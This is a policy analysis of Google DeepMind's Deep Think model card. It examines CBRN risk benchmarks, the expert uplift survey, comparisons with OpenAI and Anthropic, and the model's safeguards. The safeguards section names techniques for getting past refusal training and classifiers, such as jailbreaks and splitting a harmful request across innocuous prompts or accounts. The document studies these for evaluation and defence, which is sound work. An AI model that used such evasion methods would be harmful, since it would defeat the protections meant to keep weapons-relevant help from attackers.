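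OpenAI's capability results were mixed too. On questions about faulty laboratory procedures, ChatGPT agent did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median PhD scientist. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave ChatGPT agent ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model.

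OpenAI also gave people with scientific or technical training outside biology two one-hour quizzes about known biological threats. On one quiz, those with the agent averaged 50.5 per cent and those without it 44.7 per cent. On the other, the averages were 36.9 and 37.8 per cent. These results are weak evidence that the model was harmless, because OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, and participants used a pre-release version of the product, so safeguards may have held some of them back.

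Google published no comparison of this kind for Deep Think. In July, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven AI companies. Its *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed such a trial only for Anthropic, and not for Google DeepMind or for OpenAI, whose quiz study came out that month. In the Deep Think card, Google charted scores on multiple-choice tests and disclosed how many experts took part in its additional exercise. But it gave no figure for uplift and did not say what result would have counted as reaching the critical level, so outsiders could not challenge its judgement as they could Anthropic's.

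Google's tests covered more types of weapon than Anthropic's or OpenAI's in one respect, because Google put its own open-ended questions on biological, radiological and nuclear risks to Deep Think. Anthropic ran no internal tests for chemical, radiological or nuclear risks and relied on government partners, whose nuclear findings it did not publish. OpenAI focused its tests on biology and used the results to classify chemical risk as well.

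Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions were also easy to misread. Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI's classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, although OpenAI had said it lacked definitive evidence of that. Even a specialist comparison, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), describes Anthropic's threshold as "declared crossed" for Opus 4, with the caveat that this was provisional and precautionary. Anthropic had left open whether the model had crossed it. When a company treats a model as dangerous as a precaution, others may report the danger as established. Google's separate alert threshold should make that mistake less likely, but only if readers know that the two levels differ.

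### Reaction to the card

The alert attracted little attention. Google did not mention CBRN weapons in its launch announcement. It wrote only that it was taking "a deeper look" at the risks of more advanced models, including through "planned mitigations for critical capability levels", and referred readers to the model card for details. OpenAI, by contrast, had put its High classification in the introduction to its system card. Willison's launch-day post listed highlights from the Deep Think card but left out the alert. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?*, a weekly news round-up published the same day, called the model "extremely capable" and gave the alert one sentence, which accurately quoted Google.

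Google published the Deep Think model card, with its CBRN findings, on the day of the launch, whereas the Gemini 2.5 Pro card came out weeks after that model's launch. Google also disclosed an unfavourable finding before it had reached a final conclusion.

Specialists commented more on the other companies' decisions, but their reasons also apply to Google. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence of risk. Its *Risky Business* also commends OpenAI's detailed system card and extensive outside testing. Google also acted without definitive evidence, adding safeguards before its study was complete. It did less well on openness, since it did not name its outside testers and had only interim results from them at launch.

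After Anthropic activated ASL-3, Ho and Berg (2025) asked whether AI companies' tests measure a model's potential to help amateurs develop biological weapons, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. The same question applies to Deep Think because Google's evidence came from test questions and expert judgement and included no trial in which amateurs attempted laboratory work.

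The strongest objection to the release is that Google had not finished its assessment. It could have held Deep Think back until it knew whether the model had reached the critical level, and a delay would have affected relatively few people because access was limited to one expensive subscription. But if the safeguards were strong enough for a model at the critical level, Google did not need to settle the question before launch. Google DeepMind wrote that, according to its internal safety case, the safeguards addressed the risks it had identified. Without seeing that document, outsiders could not judge whether the safeguards justified releasing the model before the assessment was complete.

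## What the written tests of Deep Think measured

Google tested Deep Think for CBRN risk in writing with multiple-choice questions from outside organisations and open-ended questions whose answers experts assessed. Google DeepMind attributed the alert mainly to a separate red-teaming exercise with experts and to the model's general capabilities. But the written tests give the best comparison with earlier Gemini models, because Google DeepMind had put the same questions to them. Outsiders also know more about the multiple-choice sets than about any other part of Google's evidence.

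### The three benchmarks

| Question set | Made by | Questions | What they test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio | 322 | Working out why a virology experiment failed, or what to do next |
| LAB-Bench: ProtocolQA | FutureHouse | 108 | Finding the error in a laboratory protocol |
| LAB-Bench: SeqQA | FutureHouse | 600 | Understanding and manipulating DNA and protein sequences |
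| LAB-Bench: Cloning Scenarios | FutureHouse | 33 | Planning and interpreting multi-step work with DNA |
| WMDP biology | Academics and consultants | 1,520 | Knowledge close to that needed for biological weapons |
| WMDP chemistry | Academics and consultants | 412 | Knowledge close to that needed for chemical weapons |

SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure practical help, not textbook knowledge. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists submitted more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer with a web search. Of the 322 that remained, 221 include an image. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that SecureBio published the test jointly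 with the non-profit Center for AI Safety.

In the test's standard format, each question has between four and ten statements, and a model must select every true one and no false ones. Random guessing would find the right combination about once in 16 attempts with four statements, and once in 1,024 with ten. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts took the test in the same format, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and access to any resource except colleagues and language models. Virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions chosen to match their own specialities. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6 per cent on the whole test, and on the matched questions it placed in the 81st percentile of the virologists.

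The virologists worked alone, but scientists often solve such problems by asking colleagues. SecureBio suggests that models do well because the answer key reflects a consensus among several experts, and a model can learn that consensus from a wide range of written sources. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $37,000 grant to measure how groups of experts perform on the test.

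Google used an earlier version of the test, VMQA, in a format with one correct option per question. Ho and Berg point out that models find this easier than selecting all the true statements. A model that judges each statement correctly nine times in ten would get every statement right in only 59 per cent of five-statement questions and 35 per cent of ten-statement questions. Comparing Google's virology scores with the experts' 22.1 per cent would therefore exaggerate Deep Think's lead over virologists.

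The research organisation FutureHouse built LAB-Bench to measure how useful models are in everyday biology research, not how dangerous they are. For ProtocolQA, the question writers inserted an error into a protocol and asked what had caused the bad result. Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench*, part of a public library of AI tests, gives the question counts in the table, which are slightly smaller than those of FutureHouse's private version. It estimates that a trained molecular biologist would need more than ten minutes for each Cloning Scenarios question.

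Human experts scored 79 per cent on ProtocolQA. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the successor to LAB-Bench, reports that models have since passed the human score on Cloning Scenarios, but cautions that the human comparison has weaknesses. LAB-Bench lets a model choose "Insufficient information" instead of guessing, and Google's reported score does not distinguish a wrong answer from a declined one.

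The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is the only one of the three benchmarks that tests knowledge of chemical weapons. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted a public test that would not help an attacker, so they asked about knowledge that leads up to, resembles or is part of the dangerous information. They also removed questions that experts considered sensitive. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 81.6 per cent on biology and 59.7 per cent on chemistry. The table uses Li and colleagues' question counts, while Ho and Berg give 1,273 for biology and 408 for chemistry.

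Li and colleagues also checked whether the public questions were a good substitute for the sensitive ones. They tested two open models on 122 biology questions withheld as too sensitive, and the models scored about as well on these as on the public set. When the researchers trained the models to forget the relevant knowledge, both scores fell. This is good evidence that scores on the public questions track knowledge of more dangerous material, but not that scores on either set track the ability to carry out an attack.

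### Shuffled answers and average scores

As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google averaged each score over 100 runs with the answer options shuffled. Shuffling matters because a model that cannot answer a question may tend to choose the option in a particular position, such as the first.

In an invented example, two models take a test of ten questions with four options each. Both reliably answer the same four questions correctly. On the other six, one model always picks A and the other always picks D. With the options in their original order, A happens to be correct for three of those six questions and D for none.

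| | Answers known | Score in original order | Average score after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks A when unsure | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Picks D when unsure | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

After shuffling, each letter has a one-in-four chance of being correct, so each model gains an average of 1.5 points from its six guesses. A single shuffle could still give one model an advantage of about one question. Over 100 runs, the typical error in the average falls to about a tenth of a question.

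Shuffling the options stops a model from gaining by favouring a letter that is often correct, but the model still gets credit for lucky guesses. If it knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. By this formula, GPT-4's 59.7 per cent on WMDP chemistry corresponds to knowing about 46 per cent of the answers.

A model can also use clues in the wording, such as one option being more detailed than the others, and these clues remain when the options are reordered. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of safeguards that uses the WMDP biology questions, treats such shortcuts as an obstacle to measuring a model's knowledge.

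Repeating a test does not make up for a small number of questions. If one treats the questions as a random sample of possible ones, a score of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points on the 33 Cloning Scenarios questions and about 4 points on SeqQA's 600. Comparing two models on the same questions is somewhat more precise, but a small lead on Cloning Scenarios would still be weak evidence that one model is better.

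Deep Think scored higher than the best earlier Gemini model on every benchmark. Google DeepMind showed the scores in a bar chart and described only this ranking in the text. It had called Gemini 2.5 Pro's gains statistically significant, but did not make the same claim about Deep Think's. Scores rose again with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Gemini 3*.

### What the scores imply about risk

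As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google treated a low score as reassuring but did not treat a high score as proof that the model is dangerous. Li and colleagues interpret WMDP the same way, because a model that knows the relevant facts may be unable to combine them into the sequence of steps an attack requires.

A high score on a written test proves little about how dangerous a model is. SecureBio found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist on its test. Google still placed 1.5 Pro, and later 2.5 Pro, below the critical level. SecureBio cautions that its test does not measure "hazardousness per se", since all the techniques it covers are standard methods with beneficial uses.

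A low score is also limited reassurance. The virology test and WMDP leave out the most hazardous material, so a model could do badly on both and still provide dangerous information that they don't cover. An attacker needs only one agent, and an average score can hide a model's strength on it. A model that answers only 30 per cent of questions correctly might be able to answer almost any question about one agent.

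Testing a model without tools can make it look weaker than it is. Laurent and colleagues found that tools such as code execution substantially raised scores on the sequence and cloning tasks in LABBench2. An attacker using a commercial chatbot may have similar tools.

A low score would still have been reassuring, but low scores had become rare by the time Google tested Deep Think. Ho and Berg judged in June 2025 that LAB-Bench and WMDP were largely saturated, meaning that the best models scored close to the maximum. Passing a saturated test no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones. Suppose that a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous before it is tested, and that 99 per cent of dangerous models would pass. If 30 per cent of harmless models also pass, then passing raises that chance to about 27 per cent. If 95 per cent of harmless models pass, the chance stays at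 about 10 per cent.

Saturation also hides progress, since a model near the maximum score can improve it only slightly, even if it becomes much more capable. The virology test left more room for improvement. The best score Ho and Berg knew of in its standard format was 43.8 per cent, by OpenAI's o3. Models had outscored the experts, but Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was probably wrong to call the test saturated for that reason, because even o3's score was far from perfect. Google's easier format would have left less room.

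So by Google's own reasoning, Deep Think's rising scores could neither rule out the critical level nor show that the model had reached it.

### Criticism of question-based tests

Multiple-choice tests made up a large share of Google's evidence on biological risk. Ho and Berg calculated that about 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's biological-risk evaluations were automatically graded benchmarks, compared with about 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 40 per cent of Anthropic's. Their count for Google covers Gemini 2.5 Pro and excludes the additional expert exercise later carried out on Deep Think.

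They considered the virology test much more informative than the other two because it targets practical knowledge relevant to making animal pathogens. They thought WMDP's questions often read like a science quiz. They also doubted that the artificial errors in ProtocolQA resemble the mistakes people make in the lab, and noted that a real attacker could look up the correct published protocol.

Laurent and colleagues, some of whom had worked on LAB-Bench, acknowledge that they used multiple-choice answers partly to make grading easier. LABBench2 is more realistic because models must write their own answers and, in the cloning tasks, design a complete procedure, which software then checks. Accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model. A high LAB-Bench score could therefore greatly overstate how well a model does the same kind of work in more realistic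 conditions. However, LABBench2 still uses protocols with inserted errors and does not test laboratory work.

Memorisation is another problem, because a model that has memorised a fact may do as well on a question as one that understands it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they based many of WMDP's biology questions on open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, adds that developers can optimise a model for a benchmark without improving the underlying ability, and that written tests may not predict performance in a laboratory.

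Some of these weaknesses may make models look less dangerous than they are. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists the multiple-choice format among the limitations that may lead its own tests to underestimate risk, since real attackers face open-ended problems. The format can overstate a model's ability by including the correct answer among the options, which a real user would not do. It can also understate that ability, because a single question doesn't allow the follow-up and correction of a real conversation.

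Some critics object that knowledge is not what holds attackers back, because they also need equipment and materials. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may make these easier to obtain, and that some kinds of knowledge help people work around shortages. Another objection is that only someone with considerable expertise could ask the detailed questions in the virology test. SecureBio partly agrees, but argues that manuals, tutorials and AI models can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, where the test's questions begin.

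*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that policymakers should not rely on or require assessments that lack theoretical validity or methodological rigour. That is a good reason not to base a safety verdict on benchmark scores alone. The scores are still useful because, as Ho and Berg note, benchmarks are the only evaluations that allow easy numerical comparison between companies and over time. Developers continue to use them. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) includes the Virology Capabilities Test in its assessment of biological risk.

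Google's framework concerns how much a model helps a low-resourced actor, which a model's own score does not measure. Anthropic has likewise argued that a quiz is not enough, and that researchers need to compare people using AI with people using only the internet. Zhang and colleagues did this with the virology test. Novices with only the internet scored 5.1 per cent, while novices who could also use several language models scored 27.7 per cent, slightly above the experts' 22.2 per cent. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models available to them, had scored 37.6 per cent alone in SecureBio's tests, so the novices apparently did not get everything they could from the models. Only ten people took part in the study's multiple-choice tests, so the exact figures are uncertain.

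That result also suggests a more relevant baseline than the expert score of 22 per cent. The framework measures uplift against not using generative AI, so a novice attacker would start at about 5 per cent on this test. Google published no comparable figure for novices using Deep Think.

### Open-ended questions

Google's open-ended questions avoided some of these problems because the model had to answer without options to choose from. As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the questions covered biological, radiological and nuclear risks at levels from non-expert to specialist, and domain experts led the assessment. Some questions tested knowledge, some were adversarial, and others concerned dual-use science.

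Google DeepMind found that Deep Think's answers were often more detailed, and sometimes more accurate, than earlier models' answers to the same prompts. In certain fields, some answers were more precise than before and possibly detailed enough to act on, and Google called them "practically realistic". But the model did not help reliably or fully with every bottleneck step.

Google had described Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in nearly the same terms while placing that model below the alert threshold. For Deep Think, it mainly added that some answers were practically realistic. The experts may have seen a larger improvement than this wording conveys, but Google published no grades that would show this. Google also did not say whether the experts knew which model had written each answer. If they did, they might have expected better answers from the newer model and graded them more generously.

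*ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark for AI agents, recommends favoring reproducible scoring over human grading, preferably by having software check a model's output. Software checks work well for a DNA sequence or a piece of code. They would be much harder to apply to a written answer about overcoming a practical obstacle, because several approaches might work and an expert has to judge whether an amateur could follow them. Google could still have made its human grading easier to evaluate by publishing the scoring criteria.

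The questions also divided an attack into separate steps. This let Google see where the model had improved, but someone planning an attack must also know which question to ask next, notice wrong answers, and make the steps fit together. A model might answer each question well and still fail to guide a novice through the whole process. Or it might help more than the separate answers indicate, by explaining a step again or correcting a user's misunderstanding.

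Google did not run its own open-ended assessment of chemical risks for either Deep Think or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its multiple-choice evidence on chemical weapons came from the WMDP chemistry set, about a third of which tests general knowledge of the materials and their properties. Google said that its outside testers covered chemistry, but its summary of their interim findings on Deep Think does not report chemistry separately. The model card's only chemistry-specific result is that Deep Think scored higher than earlier Gemini models on about 400 multiple-choice questions.

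## The expert exercise that decided the verdict

Google DeepMind had 15 experts, eight internal and seven external, play the attacker in a set of specific scenarios, because the written tests could not show how much Deep Think would help a real attacker. The experts' findings, together with the model's general capabilities, were the main reason for the alert.

### What the experts did and found

The experts examined every part of an attack and judged the model against what a low-resourced actor would need to carry it out. A red-teamer, unlike a tester with fixed prompts, can ask follow-up questions, change approach after a poor answer, and check whether the advice for one stage fits the next.

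Google chose the scenarios using early signals from its regular tests and the model's current performance, so it probably concentrated on areas where Deep Think already looked strong. That focus suits an alarm system, because an attacker would also look for the most promising route. But the result may overstate how much the model would help in a typical scenario.

Google then surveyed the experts on how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model, and how much time the attacker would save. Their estimates of the chance of success without the model varied, but they judged that Deep Think gave "substantial uplift in some parts of the harm journey" compared with web searches.

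Google asked about success in carrying out an attack, but reported uplift only for parts of one. The critical level concerns a person's ability to cause a mass casualty event, so the answer about carrying out an attack, which Google did not report, was more relevant. Google also did not say which general capabilities it had considered, or whether the experts' findings would have triggered the alert without them.

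The answers about time are hard to interpret without the numbers. Suppose one attempt at an attack takes six months and has a 10 per cent chance of success. In two years an attacker could make four attempts, with a 34 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If a model halved the time, the attacker could make eight attempts, and the chance would rise to 57 per cent, even though each attempt would be no more likely to work. But a low-resourced actor might not be able to pay for eight attempts, in which case the time saved would matter much less.

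### What Google left out

Google's account of the exercise takes up two short paragraphs. It did not publish:

- the experts' estimates, or how far apart they were;
- the scenarios, or even which of the four types of weapon they involved;
- the stages at which the experts found substantial uplift;
- the result that would have meant no alert.

The risk of helping an attacker justifies withholding the scenarios and stages, but not the spread of the estimates or the standard for an alert.

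Anthropic published both kinds of information in April 2026, for a similar exercise on its Claude Mythos Preview model. More than a dozen experts rated the model's uplift from 0 to 4. A 2 meant specific, usable information that saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant rare insights that a world-leading specialist could offer. Anthropic would treat a median of 2 or more as a meaningful signal for its lower threshold, which concerns known weapons. A signal for its higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, required a 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three. The median was 2, two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. Anthropic published these figures without revealing how to attack anyone.

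In the month of the Deep Think alert, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a checklist for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Companies following it would state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, who graded the answers, how closely the graders agreed, and any notable disagreement about what the results meant. The first version covers benchmarks and not red-teaming, but these items would suit a survey of experts just as well. Where details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from it.

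Google did not say what would have changed its verdict, which was normal for the industry. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that none specified concretely what evidence would falsify its conclusions about the model's capabilities.

### Why the baseline matters

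The experts' disagreement about the baseline affects what "substantial uplift" can mean. In this invented example, two experts both think a model makes an attack more likely to succeed:

| | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 | 2 |
| Expert B | 1 in 10 | 2 in 10 | 2 | 100 |

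Expert A reports the larger ratio, but Expert B expects an increase 50 times as large in absolute terms. Averaging the two ratios gives an uplift of 2.5 times, while dividing the average chance with the model by the average chance without it gives about 2.0. Neither figure reflects Expert A's view that the attack is almost hopeless even with the model's help. Google's definition of the critical level does not specify whether the ratio or the absolute change counts.

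Real experts can disagree by much more than this. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked for the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028. A quarter of the forecasters answered 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter answered 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high.

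A large ratio can also reflect a small absolute change that still matters. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3 per cent for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. This fivefold increase is only 1.2 percentage points, but taken at face value it would mean an average of 1,200 additional deaths a year. Without the estimates from Google's survey, readers cannot tell whether its experts had in mind a change like Expert A's, like Expert B's, or something in between.

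### From one stage to a whole attack

Substantial uplift at one stage may change the outcome of an attack very little. If an amateur's chances of getting through an attack's three stages are 90, 40 and 2 per cent, the chance of completing it is the product, 0.72 per cent.

| What the model changes | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.72% |
| First stage, from 90% to 100% | 0.8% |
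| Second stage, from 40% to 80% | 1.44% |
| Third stage, from 2% to 10% | 3.6% |

An expert would reasonably call the help at the second stage substantial, since it doubles the amateur's chance of success at that stage. But a gain of 40 percentage points there helps the attacker less than a gain of 8 points at the third stage, which is the bottleneck. Google's finding could describe a gain at either stage.

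Multiplying the chances also assumes that the stages are independent. But a flawed product from one stage may look fine and then cause a failure at the next. A model that helps an amateur with each stage separately might still leave them unable to trace such a failure to its cause.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends collecting an estimate for each stage, with a range of uncertainty, and combining them by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer repeatedly draws a random value from each range and multiplies the values, which shows how widely the overall chance could vary. The range can be very wide because errors at each stage multiply. If experts overestimated the uplift factor twofold at each of five stages, the combined figure would be 32 times too high. Google did not report such a calculation for Deep Think, and its experts may have judged the whole attack directly.

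### How good experts are at judging uplift

Parry and colleagues ran a rare direct test of whether experts can predict how much language models help amateurs. They asked their 77 forecasters to predict the result of a randomised trial in which novices attempted three laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had language models from mid-2025. The figures below are the median forecasts of the share of novices who would complete all three tasks.

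| | Internet only | Internet and language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant. Most forecasters had expected the models to help much more than they did. The virologists' predictions of the success rates were the furthest off, but they also implied the smallest ratio of success with AI to success without it. Their main mistake was to overestimate what novices could do in a laboratory, with or without AI. The groups of forecasters were small, so these differences between them are uncertain.

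The virologists' mistake fits a well-known bias. People who know a subject well tend to overestimate how much others know, and warning them does little to correct it. Google's experts had to make the same kind of judgement when they estimated what a low-resourced actor could do with Deep Think's answers. An expert knows what to ask, can fill the gaps in a brief answer, and may not notice doing so. The bias can also lead an expert to underestimate the model's help, by dismissing advice as obvious when it would have saved an amateur months.

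Later tests of another Gemini model suggest that how much the model helps depends heavily on the user's training. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro might save technically trained people time, but that it gave less trained people minimal help and sometimes made them do worse.

Google reported no control group for the Deep Think exercise, so the experts apparently had to imagine how an attacker would fare with web searches alone. Red-teaming can include such a group. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* describes a 2024 study in which the research organisation RAND divided 45 participants into teams and randomly assigned each team to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The teams with a model did not score significantly higher. When Google tested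 Gemini 3 Pro, it provided a short summary of what the internet alone would offer at each stage of a scenario. This is weaker than a control group, but it gives all the experts the same baseline.

Fifteen experts is also a small panel, particularly if Google divided them among several types of weapon. If ten of 15 randomly chosen experts considered the uplift substantial, the true share among all such experts could be anywhere from about 38 to 88 per cent, and Google's experts were not a random sample. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that meaningful estimates required knowledge of both the weapons and the models, and that few people have both.

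With so few people, one odd answer can shift the average considerably. If 14 experts think a model doubles the chance of success and one thinks it multiplies it by 30, the average is 3.9 while the median is still 2. Such answers occurred in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), where one expert apparently overlooked the stated baseline and gave an estimate three times lower, and another gave the same estimate for every task, regardless of difficulty.

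Better survey methods can reduce some of these errors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts make their own estimates, discuss them as a group, and then revise them. Each expert also gives a range around their best guess, which helps limit overconfidence. Google may have done something similar, but its description of the survey is too brief to tell. Google also reported the result only as "substantial", a word one expert might use for a doubling and another only for a tenfold increase. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* calls purely verbal descriptions of uncertainty inadequate, partly for this reason.

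Despite these problems, Google could not easily have done without expert judgement. People who estimate cyberattack risk can draw on decades of recorded incidents, but there is no comparable record of biological attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* therefore treats expert panels as the critical source of uplift estimates in biology, and recommends that they include specialists in biological weapons and biodefence as well as biosecurity.

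Experts can also find faults that a benchmark score would not show. Anthropic's red-teamers noticed that Mythos Preview preferred elaborate methods to simpler ones that would work, and that it built on a user's bad assumptions instead of challenging them. One red-teamer found technical advice that would have guaranteed failure, which an amateur might have followed and a multiple-choice test would probably have missed. But several reported that the model helped most where they knew least, and one cautioned that this might be partly because they could not spot its mistakes outside their own fields.

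Expert forecasts also err in different directions. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19*, experts gave ranges they expected to be right 75 per cent of the time, but fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside them. Most of their predictions for deaths and infections were well below the actual numbers. Laypeople were even less accurate and more overconfident.

On balance, the exercise was a reasonable basis for an alert but a poor one for estimating how much risk Deep Think added. An alert is supposed to err on the side of caution, because a false alarm does far less harm than a missed danger. The eight experts worked for the company that wanted to release the model, which might have made them reluctant to report a problem. They reported substantial uplift anyway, so this conflict of interest is less worrying than it would have been after a reassuring verdict.

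Reliance on a few experts becomes harder to defend as models improve. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for depending on evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons. It accepts Anthropic's conclusion that the model was probably below the higher threshold, but calls for more experts and an independent check of the unpublished evidence. Google's panel was larger, and almost half its members came from outside the company, but its evidence was even harder to check because Google published no ratings.

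### What the outside testers found

Google also had a few specialist groups, separate from the seven external experts, test Deep Think with their own methods. These groups had generally found that earlier Gemini models lacked the consistent, verified detail an actor with few resources would need.

The groups had only interim results when Google released Deep Think. They found that the model was good at breaking down complex questions, planned better than before, and showed specific technical ability that was sometimes practical enough to act on. But its answers varied and occasionally contained inconsistencies or mistakes that only an expert would recognise.

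Such mistakes matter much more to an amateur than to a specialist. Suppose a protocol has 20 steps, the model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. A user who cannot spot mistakes has a 36 per cent chance of getting a sound protocol, compared with 90 per cent for a user who corrects nine mistakes in ten. An expert red-teamer could therefore get far more from the same answers than the low-resourced actor in Google's definition.

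Like the experts in Google's exercise, the outside groups found that Deep Think had improved and that some of its answers could be useful to an attacker. Google's experts reported substantial uplift in some parts of an attack, while the outside groups more cautiously reported "some increase in capabilities" and some of the same limitations as in earlier models.

The two findings are compatible, since a model can be very useful at one stage and unreliable over a whole attack. The outside groups may also have used different scenarios, or may not have compared the model with web searches. Google's summary of their work does not include an estimate of uplift, their view on whether the model had reached either threshold, or separate results for each type of weapon.

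Google did not name the groups that tested Deep Think, and it summarised their findings itself. It compared this testing to "an external audit", but a company's auditors normally sign their opinion. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside organisations that test its models, but it did not say who had tested Deep Think for CBRN risks.

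## The safeguards Google cited and the unpublished safety case

Google released Deep Think before it knew whether the model had reached the critical level, so its case for the release depended on safeguards. The Deep Think card describes them in little more than a page, explaining what each one does but not how well any of them works.

### Blocking dangerous answers

Threat modelling, the first item on Google's list, helps the company decide which answers to block but does not itself block any. Safeguards that focus on the bottleneck steps can leave most of chemistry and biology unrestricted. They may also miss a route that Google's specialists did not consider, or a step the specialists wrongly thought was easy.

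Google then used "model-level and system-level interventions" to stop Deep Think from giving answers that would materially help an attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) explains that model-level safeguards change the model itself, for instance by training it to refuse harmful requests, while system-level safeguards operate outside it. A common system-level safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that estimates how likely a prompt or an answer is to be harmful and can block it.

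Refusal training alone is fragile. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that it mostly changes the first few words of a response, and that users can often bypass it with prompts known as jailbreaks. They doubt that training can ever make a model completely robust. A similar problem in image-recognition systems remains largely unsolved after a decade and over 9,000 papers.

A classifier can catch a dangerous answer even after a jailbreak has worked on the model. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that users may get past classifiers by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts or spreading it across several accounts.

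Google did not specify which of these techniques it used against CBRN misuse. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, criticised the company for revealing almost nothing about its safeguards, not even that it used classifiers to block bad outputs. Google lists "safety filtering" among general safety measures elsewhere in the card, but gives no detail.

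Google was slightly more specific in November 2025, when it released Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind said it tries to block responses that help with an attack "in a concrete way" and to allow those that are abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook. Google may have drawn a similar line for Deep Think. Such a line is hard to apply to practical laboratory details that appear in no textbook but that honest researchers need every day.

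Google also limited how many prompts a user could send. Rate limits slow attackers who are collecting information or searching for a jailbreak by trial and error. According to Google, the limits and the blocking measures together make it "substantially harder" to extract harmful information.

### Monitoring, bans and red-teaming

Google monitors usage in two tiers. An automated system flags possible misuse, and human reviewers, including CBRN specialists, then read the flagged prompts and responses. The monitoring runs offline, separately from the live conversation, so Google can use slower and more powerful tools than a real-time filter allows. Google also uses the results to check whether its other safeguards work and to discover new kinds of misuse.

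The human tier is necessary because misuse is rare. Suppose attackers send 100 of the million prompts a model receives each day. If the automated tier flagged 90 per cent of the attackers' prompts and 0.5 per cent of the others, it would flag 90 dangerous prompts and about 5,000 harmless ones. About one flag in 57 would be correct, so banning every flagged user would punish mostly innocent people.

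Google may limit or disable an account for egregious misuse after human review. A ban helps only if the attacker still needs more answers, so its value depends on how quickly reviewers act and how easily a banned user can open another account. Google reported neither. Shah and colleagues also recommend considering identity checks and restricting access to vetted users, but Google did not list either among Deep Think's safeguards.

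Finally, Google had red teams attack the safeguards. The 15-expert exercise that led to the alert was separate and measured what the model could do. The red teams looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any question, and for jailbreaks that work only on a particular question. Google used their findings to improve the safeguards, and said it could quickly update its blocking measures when it discovered new types of misuse.

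Google describes these measures as "planned" in one part of the card, which could suggest that some were not ready at launch. But elsewhere it describes them as "now in place".

### Protecting the weights: RAND's SL2

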